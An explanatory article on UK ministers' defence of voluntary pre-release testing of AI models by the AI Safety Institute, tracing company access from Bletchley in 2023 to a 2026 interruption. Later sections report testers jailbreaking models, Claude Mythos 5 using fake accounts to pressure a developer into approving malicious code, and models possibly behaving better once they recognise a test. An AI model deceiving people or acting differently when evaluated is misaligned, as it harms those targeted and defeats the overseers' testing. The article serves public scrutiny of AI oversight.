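# Michelle Donelan's 2024 defence of voluntary AI model testing in the UK

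## The testing agreement of November 2023 and the reports that companies had not kept it

Michelle Donelan was the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government until the general election of July 2024. In spring 2024 she was defending an arrangement under which AI companies voluntarily let the government test their newest models. Journalists had reported that most of the companies were not doing so, but Donelan maintained that testing was going ahead as agreed and that legislation should wait. Whether she was right depends largely on what the companies had agreed to.

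The testing arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK called the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about AI's risks. A smaller group reached the understanding on testing on the second day. China was absent that day and did not put its name to the understanding, Rappler reported.

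Sunak and Donelan used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The institute was part of Donelan's department and had about two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which has a foreword by Donelan, the government gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its staff were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. The evaluations would cover misuse (such as help with cybercrime or weapons), harms to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control.

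The same paper said that AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". AISI also had no statutory power to require a company to hand over a model for testing, so it could test models before release only with the company's permission.

### What the participants agreed

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, sets out the Bletchley testing agreement. The parties are ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing the next generation of models. They acknowledged that tests should look for dangerous capabilities and should happen both before and after deployment.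 Developers remained responsible for devising and running their own safety tests.

No company promised in that document to hand over every new model, or any particular model. The participants did not agree on how much notice AISI would get, how long it could test, what kind of access it would have, or what a company would do about a bad result. The firmest promise came from the UK, which said AISI would build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

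In wording that became important later, the governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this makes the US government chiefly responsible for the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the UK government for those of Google DeepMind. A further sentence preserved the responsibility of governments wherever a model is deployed, so the UK kept an interest in American models used there. But the text does not clearly give a British institute any claim on an American company's unreleased model.

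Ministers described a stronger agreement than the session statement did. In the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement", with governments and companies testing models together before and after release. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement", though he also said the partnership rested on "a series of principles". He then welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". This claim about access is separate from the one about testing, and nothing in the session statement corresponds to it.

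The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included statements of support from seven company leaders, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Nick Clegg of Meta. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely", and Clegg to helping develop workable benchmarks. None of the seven promised access to a model, though the companies may well have made such a promise in private. Sunak said that day that he had the co-operation he needed so far, but that binding requirements would probably be necessary in the end (Guernsey Press, 2023).

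Donelan went further than Sunak. A week after the summit she told MPs that the government had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She called it a "game changer" and "monumental", and assured the House that AISI would test the models due out in the next six months before their release. Her guarantee and her description of the testing as government-led contrasted with the participants' own wording, which had described collaboration. Matt Rodda, for Labour, asked what would happen if a company decided it no longer wanted to co-operate, and whether any mechanism could stop it. Donelan defended the agreement's importance but described no such mechanism.

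The stronger version spread to trade and non-profit publications. Trade journalists at Information Age noted that the deal was "legally non-binding", but wrote that companies had signed up to have their latest models tested. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, reported that eight leading labs had agreed to give several governments early access to their models.

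### The older promise, and who had made it

Part of the confusion comes from a pledge made before the summit. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The pledge looks firmer than the November text because it names companies and uses the word "committed", but it was vague about what they had promised. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), negotiators had agreed the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street then had to try to work out what the phrase meant.

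*Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, reported that the UK had secured a voluntary commitment before the summit from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give AISI pre-release access to their latest models. This adds Microsoft to the three companies on Sunak's list. Meta is on neither list. It was a party only to the November statement, so the case that Meta broke a promise depends entirely on how much one reads into the words "recognised the importance".

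### Four questions about access

A claim that AISI has access leaves at least four things unspecified, though both sides in 2024 talked about "access" as if a company either gave it or did not.

Because access is voluntary, each company decides whether to grant it for each new model. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, but in September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

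The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* describes tests that AISI ran in April 2024 on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour, using models that were already publicly available. Such research is useful, but it needs no special permission and comes too late to affect a model's launch. Pre-deployment testing requires earlier access, which AISI had to Google's Gemini Ultra, according to three people who spoke to TIME. Even then, the model may change before the public gets it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and a company builds its products on another.

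The depth of access varies just as much. At the most basic level, a tester types prompts and reads the answers. With the safeguards removed, the tester can also tell whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or merely refuses to. Deeper access includes the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The UK asked for weights in 2023, but TIME reported that the companies regarded this as a nonstarter, and that officials dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. The two sides settled on tests run on the companies' own servers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, so that their staff could not watch, and AISI's testers agreed not to type in anything classified. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could work around the ban on classified material by asking for detailed help with a harmless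 virus and inferring from the answer what the model could do with a dangerous one. He also accepted that, with the access AISI had, some experiments were possible only inside the companies.

Even if AISI has early and deep access to a model and finds a serious problem, it can pass its results to the developer but has no power to delay the release. Outsiders often cannot tell what the developer did next, because the institute frequently publishes neither its results nor the company's response, citing security and intellectual property.

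### What was missing in early 2024

The first public sign of trouble came in February 2024, when the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a fault. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), an account of that report in the state-owned China Daily, names Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had volunteered for testing. Unnamed people close to the companies pointed out that the law did not oblige the companies to change or delay a product because of AISI's findings, and urged the institute to work faster.

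Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, answered on LinkedIn that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson called pre-deployment access one of the key agreements companies had signed up to at the summit, and expected them to act on any risks before launching. So by February the government was holding companies to the ministers' account of what was agreed at Bletchley rather than to the written text. A complaint that tests are slow suggests that some testing was happening. According to Digital Watch, in another summary of the story, AISI's work by then covered unreleased models such as Gemini Ultra.

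The more damaging report came from Politico in late April. Citing unnamed people close to the matter, its journalists wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI pre-deployment access, and that Google DeepMind had given some. The Center for AI Safety described this in its newsletter as a collapse of the November commitments. Anthropic was the clearest case, because it had released Claude 3, which the Center described as the most powerful language model then available to the public, without giving AISI a chance to test it first. Politico's claim about OpenAI and Meta was narrower than the newsletter suggested. It concerned models that the two companies were about to release, so either company could still have granted AISI access within days.

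The companies offered several explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. The February complaints partly support this, because a company cannot easily plan a launch around a test of unknown length. The difficulty is a weaker excuse for allowing no time at all for testing before release, four months after the summit.

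Clegg objected on Meta's behalf that companies could not satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety replied in its newsletter that the US had itself agreed to collaborate with the UK on testing. That is a fair point, but the Bletchley text refers to models developed within each government's own country, which supports Meta's position more than the Center acknowledged.

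Other people at the companies, whom Politico did not name, worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases. The worry about leaks would be strong if AISI had still wanted the model weights, but it is less persuasive when testers type prompts into a model on the company's own servers. Delays are inherent in pre-deployment testing, as anyone who agreed to the principle at Bletchley presumably knew.

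Three weeks later the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the pre-release access AISI had requested. Its researchers were citing recent press reports, so their statement does not independently confirm the claim. They did not say which four developers they meant. If they meant the four they listed as having made the commitment, their four included Microsoft instead of Meta, which was among Politico's four.

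On the fourth question, they made their own argument that better access alone would not fix the system, drawing on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations. Developers can game tests by training models on them, and a model's safety depends on the product that someone builds with it. They compared AISI's position to testing a new drug to standards set solely by the manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval. They concluded that Parliament should give AISI and other regulators legal powers to compel access to models and training data, and to block releases.

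The Center for AI Safety thought the companies had broken their word, and took the episode as a strong sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers of its newsletter's online edition then asked where the commitment could be found. One reply conceded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, whose spirit the companies had violated, but that nobody could show they had broken a specific written commitment. The newsletter's opening paragraph was rewritten to set out the evidence more clearly.

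That reply seems about right. The best evidence for an unwritten promise is how the companies responded to journalists. Clark talked about difficulty and Clegg about jurisdiction, but neither said that his company had never made such a promise, which was the obvious defence if it was true. This suggests that a promise existed, though a company still negotiating terms with AISI might also have preferred not to contradict the prime minister in public. Anthropic could release Claude 3 untested by AISI without breaching the written text, but doing so would not match the account of Bletchley that Donelan had given to MPs.

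## What Donelan said about access, and what was known at the time

Donelan's guarantee to MPs in November 2023 covered the models due out in the following six months. On 13 December, about five weeks into that period, she gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs who scrutinise her department. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, said academics at Harvard had told him they worried that a few very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan rejected this. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records her reply that "the proof is in the pudding", because the companies had voluntarily signed up to pre-deployment testing. They had also published their safety policies when she asked.

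Earlier in the session, Rebecca Long Bailey, also Labour, had asked whether the testing announced at Bletchley had begun. Donelan said that it had, but only on previous models, because the next generation were "not ready to be evaluated yet". By her account, then, none of the companies had yet had occasion to keep the promise she cited as evidence of their good faith.

Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the committee, doubted the companies' motives. "They would say that, wouldn't they?", he remarked, pointing out that established companies tend to block newer rivals. Donelan replied that she was aware of the risk and had also consulted small companies and civil society. In the same answer she listed access for evaluations among the things that companies "need to do more of", so she does not seem to have regarded access as settled.

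She was more confident about AISI's ability to test models. She said it could already evaluate them, while the EU's equivalent would not be fully functional for two to three years. But being able to test models did not guarantee AISI access to unreleased ones.

On 6 February 2024, Donelan told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AISI "is already testing the models", after Baroness Harding asked what progress it had made in assessing risks (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Donelan would not give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing, because some of that information was commercially sensitive. She had just described its job as testing before and after deployment, so the peers could easily have taken "the models" to mean new ones. That was probably right for at least one model, since press reports that week said AISI was working on Google's Gemini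 Ultra, which was then unreleased.

At the start of April she was in Washington to sign an agreement on joint safety testing with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary. She told TIME that the Americans could rely on AISI while they set up their own institute, "because ours is up and running and fully functioning". This was again a claim about AISI's readiness, and TIME's article includes no comment from her on whether companies had given AISI access. The two governments planned to run their joint exercise on a model already available to the public, so they needed no company's permission.

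### The exchange with Greg Clark

Clark asked Donelan about access in the Commons on 17 April 2024. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), he said that leading developers were expected to release more sophisticated models imminently, and asked her to confirm that AISI had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models where AISI had requested it.

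Donelan replied that AISI was testing models both before and after deployment, "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park", and that no other institute had done so before it. She could not say which models it was testing, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". The government expected "relevant action to be taken" where AISI found risks. She said that developers were responsible for the safety of their models and that the government was committed to holding them to account.

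Clark had asked about a particular group of models, but Donelan replied about a type of work AISI did, pre-deployment testing. Her reply would be true even if only one of four leading developers let AISI test its upcoming model and the other three gave no access. Politico described roughly this situation soon afterwards.

One model was enough to make Donelan's statement true, and the Chancellor had already disclosed in that spring's Budget that AISI had tested a frontier model before its deployment. Her reference to models "we are testing" could also refer to released models, since AISI spent part of that April testing models that were already public.

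Whether the testing was "in line with the agreement" depends on which account of the agreement one uses. Almost any testing would comply with the written text, but the guarantee Donelan had given MPs in November was stricter. Clark assumed the stricter account in his question, and Donelan did not correct him. Most MPs listening would reasonably have taken her answer as a yes.

Donelan said even less about Clark's second question. She said that the government expected action, but not whether AISI had found any risks or asked for changes, or whether a developer had made or refused them. She also did not explain how the government would hold a developer to account when AISI could not demand access to a model or delay its release.

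Donelan knew the objection to relying on companies' goodwill. On the same day, she sent Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, the government's response to the committee's report on large language models (Donelan, 2024). The response quotes the peers' warning that "relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve".

Ministers answer such questions in a few sentences, and if AISI was still negotiating over a forthcoming model, a "no" might have been out of date within days. But Donelan could have said, without naming any company, that talks were continuing or that AISI had tested only some new models.

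### After Politico's report

Clark's committee later dated the Politico story to 19 April 2024, two days after the exchange. Donelan had therefore answered before Politico published evidence that three of the four main developers had withheld access, though her answer could easily be mistaken for a rebuttal. As the minister responsible for AISI, however, she could have found out for herself which companies had given it models.

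Donelan is not known to have replied publicly to Politico's story. When she went to South Korea in May for the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit, her announcements were about other things, including a San Francisco office for AISI, a partnership with Canada and a programme to make society more resilient to AI risks. The fullest official statements on access that month came from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister in her department.

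Hogarth's account, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), appeared just before the summit, alongside AISI's first published test results. AISI had tested five models that anyone could already use, and found that basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. The finding was useful, but AISI could have made it without Bletchley.

Hogarth wrote only briefly about pre-deployment testing. He said AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", citing the Chancellor's announcement, and that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies", about which AISI would share more in due course. Engagement could mean that companies had handed over several more models, or that they were still discussing terms. If AISI had by then tested new models from most of the leading companies, Hogarth had good reason to say so,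 because a damaging story had claimed otherwise a month earlier. He may have been bound by confidentiality, but he had already mentioned one test without naming the model.

Bhatti told MPs on 23 May that AISI had "conducted its first pre-deployment testing" on advanced AI systems, according to the House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The plural "systems" might mean more than Hogarth's one model, but "first" does not suggest an established routine. Labour's Chris Bryant then asked whether the companies at Bletchley had shared their models with AISI before deploying them, as the prime minister had pledged they would. Bhatti accepted that the agreements were voluntary and talked about breast cancer scans, strokes, election security and investment in the UK, but did not answer the question about models.

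Both men also described the Bletchley agreement more modestly than ministers had in November. In February, Hogarth had said companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, but he now wrote that they had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". According to Bhatti, world leaders and companies had agreed to "the principle that states have a role" in testing. Both descriptions are closer to the written text than Donelan's "Government-led testing". Perhaps the two men were being careful, but their wording made it easier to say that the agreement had been kept.

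### The committee's request for names

Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called the general election. The MPs noted that Donelan had not confirmed which models AISI would test before release, and that nobody had done so since. They cited Politico's report that only Google DeepMind had allowed such testing. They wrote that if AISI could not get access to unreleased models, this would undermine its mission and its ability to increase public trust.

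The committee's "if" left Politico's claim about the companies unconfirmed. The committee had questioned Donelan twice, once in its own hearing and once through its chair in the Commons, but still had to rely on a news story for the basic facts. Its report is good evidence of what Parliament had been unable to find out, but it doesn't independently support Politico's claim.

To settle the matter, the MPs asked the government for a detailed account:

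- which models AISI had tested before deployment, what the tests involved and, in summary, what they found
- whether developers had made changes as a result, and whether any had declined to
- which models AISI had been unable to get access to, and why
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification

The committee wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. Clark was less guarded in UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, which quotes him as saying that the summit had produced an agreement that "developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". He had heard Donelan's evidence and read the official documents, but he still understood the agreement in this stronger sense.

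### Whether confidentiality justified the silence

Donelan had serious reasons for not naming models. A company's launch dates and the abilities of its next product are valuable to its competitors, and if a minister told the Commons that AISI was testing a particular unreleased model, she would reveal it before the company did. Because access was voluntary, a company that did not trust AISI to keep quiet could stop providing models, and some people at the companies were already worried about leaks. Detailed results can also be dangerous if they show which model is most helpful to someone building a weapon.

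Ministers who cite confidentiality also have to do so consistently. If they confirmed access whenever they had it, people would soon learn that a refusal to comment meant they did not. Donelan had given the same reason to the Lords in February, more than two months before Politico's story, so she did not invent it to deflect that story.

Yet most of this protects only models that are still secret. Once a company has released a model, saying whether AISI tested it beforehand can't reveal the launch date. Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 had both been released by 17 April. The government could also have given totals, such as how many models AISI had asked for and how many it had received. With so few developers, people might have guessed the names from the totals, but the Chancellor had accepted a little of that risk when he announced the first test.

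Refusals are harder still to treat as a commercial secret, because a company that turns AISI down has given it no confidential information about the model. There is a practical reason for discretion, since naming the company might embarrass it and make later negotiations harder. But embarrassment was also almost the only sanction available. Donelan and others had publicly credited the companies for signing up at Bletchley. If the government then kept any refusals private, the companies could keep that credit without allowing the testing.

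Secrecy also weakened the reason for having AISI. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government was wary of relying solely on companies' own tests, partly because companies had a commercial incentive to rush to market. He compared it to companies "marking their own homework". Testing by AISI helps with that problem, but the public has little basis for confidence if it cannot learn which companies have given AISI access. It was also hard for MPs to assess Donelan's promise to hold developers to account when she would not tell them what the developers had done.

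Confidentiality was a good reason for Donelan not to name the unreleased models on AISI's servers or discuss what AISI had found in them. But it does not explain why she could not tell Clark whether AISI was getting the access it had asked for, at least to models that had since gone on sale.

The committee's request passed to the Labour government elected in July 2024. Its reply, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), came out on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that ministers answered the questions about access by saying AISI was working with multiple developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. This was the same argument Donelan had made, although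 a Labour frontbencher had earlier pressed Bhatti on exactly this point.

Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a summary by another law firm, reports that the reply described continuing work to secure access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. If the government was still seeking these agreements fourteen months after Bletchley, the understanding reached there had not by itself secured the access that Donelan described to MPs in November 2023.

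Ministers were still using her wording two years later. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI pre-deployment access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a Labour minister in the same department, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He cited security as well as commercial sensitivities, and said that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

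## How much access the institute has had since 2024

Ministers would not name the models AISI had tested, but they did say how many there were. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the total had reached 16 by November 2024, a year after Bletchley. Officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading", and that AISI now wanted to work with more companies. On 28 October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, put the total at over 30 in a written answer on Parallel Parliament.

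These totals show that leading companies kept working with AISI after the bad press of spring 2024, but not how often they gave it pre-deployment access. Narayan wrote in the same answer that AISI tests models both before and after deployment, and neither total separates the two. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models that were already public. If officials counted those five, they make up nearly a third of the first year's 16. Officials also didn't say how many frontier models the companies had released in the meantime, so nobody can calculate a rate from the totals.

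Narayan made a more useful claim in August 2026, by then as AI minister with a seat in the cabinet. He told Paul Sandle of Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. That would be a large improvement on April 2024, when Politico found that one of four leading developers had given such access. Some outside support comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, which described AISI as the only non-US body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

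The word "Western" excludes every Chinese developer. None of them was party to the Bletchley testing agreement, so none has broken it, but a large part of the industry falls outside the arrangement. Some Western models are also left out, since Narayan said only "almost every", and he did not say whose they are. The companies officials and journalists name are nearly always OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes followed by "and others". Meta, Mistral and xAI were at Bletchley, but the government has not said whether they let AISI test their models early. When a parliamentarian asked about Meta and xAI by name in January 2026, Narayan declined to answer.

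### Early access in practice

The institute's access began to improve while Donelan was still in office. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, two weeks before the general election, it said that AISI had tested the model before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic had released Claude 3 three months earlier without such a test.

In the autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model before Anthropic released it on 22 October. They tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development. AISI's testers routinely got round the safeguards they were given, using both public jailbreaks and their own. The two institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. They published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release. This was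 the kind of pre-deployment testing of an American company's model that Donelan had promised, but Anthropic still released the model even though AISI could defeat its safeguards.

By 2026 the models were far more capable and AISI's findings more alarming. In April it published an evaluation of a preview version of Claude Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, as saying that other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work.

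Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations, so there may never be a public version for AISI to test. If a company refuses early access to an ordinary chatbot, AISI can still test it from launch day, but a company can prevent AISI from testing a restricted model at all.

It is harder to find out how long AISI gets to test a model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The length of the attack is little guide to how long the testers had the model. The red team also bombarded an AI system, which the newspaper agreed not to name, with thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

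The clearest hint about the timing of AISI's tests concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 and rates as having "critical" cyber capability. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, places AISI's test in the same week as the release. If the testers finished only days before the launch, OpenAI had very little time to act on anything serious they found.

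AISI now also gives models tools and watches what they do with them, which is a more demanding test than asking questions. In one such evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have been able to tell they were being evaluated. The second explanation would weaken pre-deployment testing in general, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be dangerous in use. An outside tester who sees only a model's behaviour will struggle to tell which explanation is right.

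### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the 2024 reports, Google DeepMind was the only company said to have given AISI early access, but in 2025 it was the one accused of breaking a promise.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental. Its first safety report on the model came out three weeks later and gave little detail. A fuller report at the end of April mentioned outside testers but did not name them. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google of violating the safety commitments it had signed in Seoul in May 2024. They wanted to know, among other things, whether any government had tested the model.

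Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments, that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it said it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

AISI did test Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the government could properly have included it in its total of more than 30. But this was not pre-deployment testing, because members of the public were using the model before AISI had it. Google's "experimental" label is a weak defence, because a company that can release a model under that label before giving it to testers can avoid early testing whenever it is in a hurry.

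Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it also could not use Nick Clegg's excuse that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Its models, more than any other developer's, should have reached AISI on time. But the lapse seems to have been temporary, because the parliamentarian who questioned Narayan in January 2026 credited the company with giving AISI early access to Gemini 3.

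### What developers did with AISI's findings

In 2024 Greg Clark asked Donelan whether developers changed their models when AISI asked them to, and she did not say. The companies have since partly answered the question.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had been attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI had made engineering changes in response to some of them. OpenAI had given the testers unusually deep access, including versions of its models with some protections switched off and non-public details of how the safeguards worked. That month, Anthropic described similar work with AISI and its American counterpart. One jailbreak that the government testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack would not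 have stopped related ones.

Official accounts agree with this but are vaguer. *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Parliament was told in April 2026 that AISI's findings lead to real changes before models are deployed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite the annual report of AISI's parent department, which credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Clark's committee asked in 2024 how many vulnerabilities developers had fixed and how many they had left alone, but did not get this information.

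Companies also have good reason to make the known fixes, because a jailbreak is a fault in their product and skilled attackers are reporting it for free. Voluntary co-operation would face a harder test if AISI found a model too dangerous to release on schedule and the company had to choose between acting on the finding and launching on time. There is no public case of a company delaying a release because AISI asked it to. This part of Donelan's defence has held up better than her critics in 2024 might have expected, but mainly where the interests of AISI and the companies coincide.

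### The interruption of September and October 2026

Less than a month after Narayan's claim about almost every Western model, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The announcement gave no reason for leaving AISI out. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic. It said that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

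According to Politico, Anthropic had already bypassed AISI with Claude 3 in March 2024, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before sharing it with AISI. These cases contradict Jones's statement that Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time with Mythos 5.1. They also contradict the Financial Times's description, relayed by The Next Web, of Mythos 5.1 as the first major model kept from AISI before launch. Mythos 5.1 differed from the earlier cases in that American organisations had access to it while AISI did not.

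An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

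Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. That makes the request a likely reason for Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic has not said so. On 22 September, in the same week as the request, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

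The US government had been moving in this direction since the summer. In June the same White House office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a launch in advance. That month the government also directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers while it worked out how to comply, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The government lifted the controls on one of the models, Fable 5, in July.

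On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the September request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher (2026), summarising the Telegraph's story in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Narayan for the reversal and says it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

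The British government responded formally the next day with a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). In it, Narayan said that ministers had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a small departure from Donelan's practice and from his own answer in January. The word "retain" suggests that access had never stopped, but he did not mention the White House request or say whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1.

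Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, AISI had by then been without the model for almost six weeks.

This failure had a different cause from the one in 2024. Companies said then that they held back because early testing was awkward for them, and AISI could make it less awkward by testing faster and keeping quiet about the results. In September 2026 the obstacle was the companies' own government, and Narayan had to negotiate with Washington to remove it. OpenAI does not seem to have been reluctant, since it had let AISI test its most powerful model only three weeks before the request became public. Donelan had defended the arrangement by pointing to the companies' good faith, but AISI would have lost access even if they had acted in perfect good faith.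 A British law requiring companies to hand over their models might not have helped either, because it could have left them with contradictory instructions from two governments.

However, voluntary access made the American request easier to grant. Most reports describe it as a request, although Butcher calls it an order. Anthropic had no legal obligation to AISI that it could have cited to refuse, and a company in that position has little reason to quarrel with its home government on behalf of a foreign one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth".

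Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start". He wrote that any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". AISI quickly regained access because the White House changed its mind, which counts against the bleakest version of his forecast, but the White House could change its mind again.

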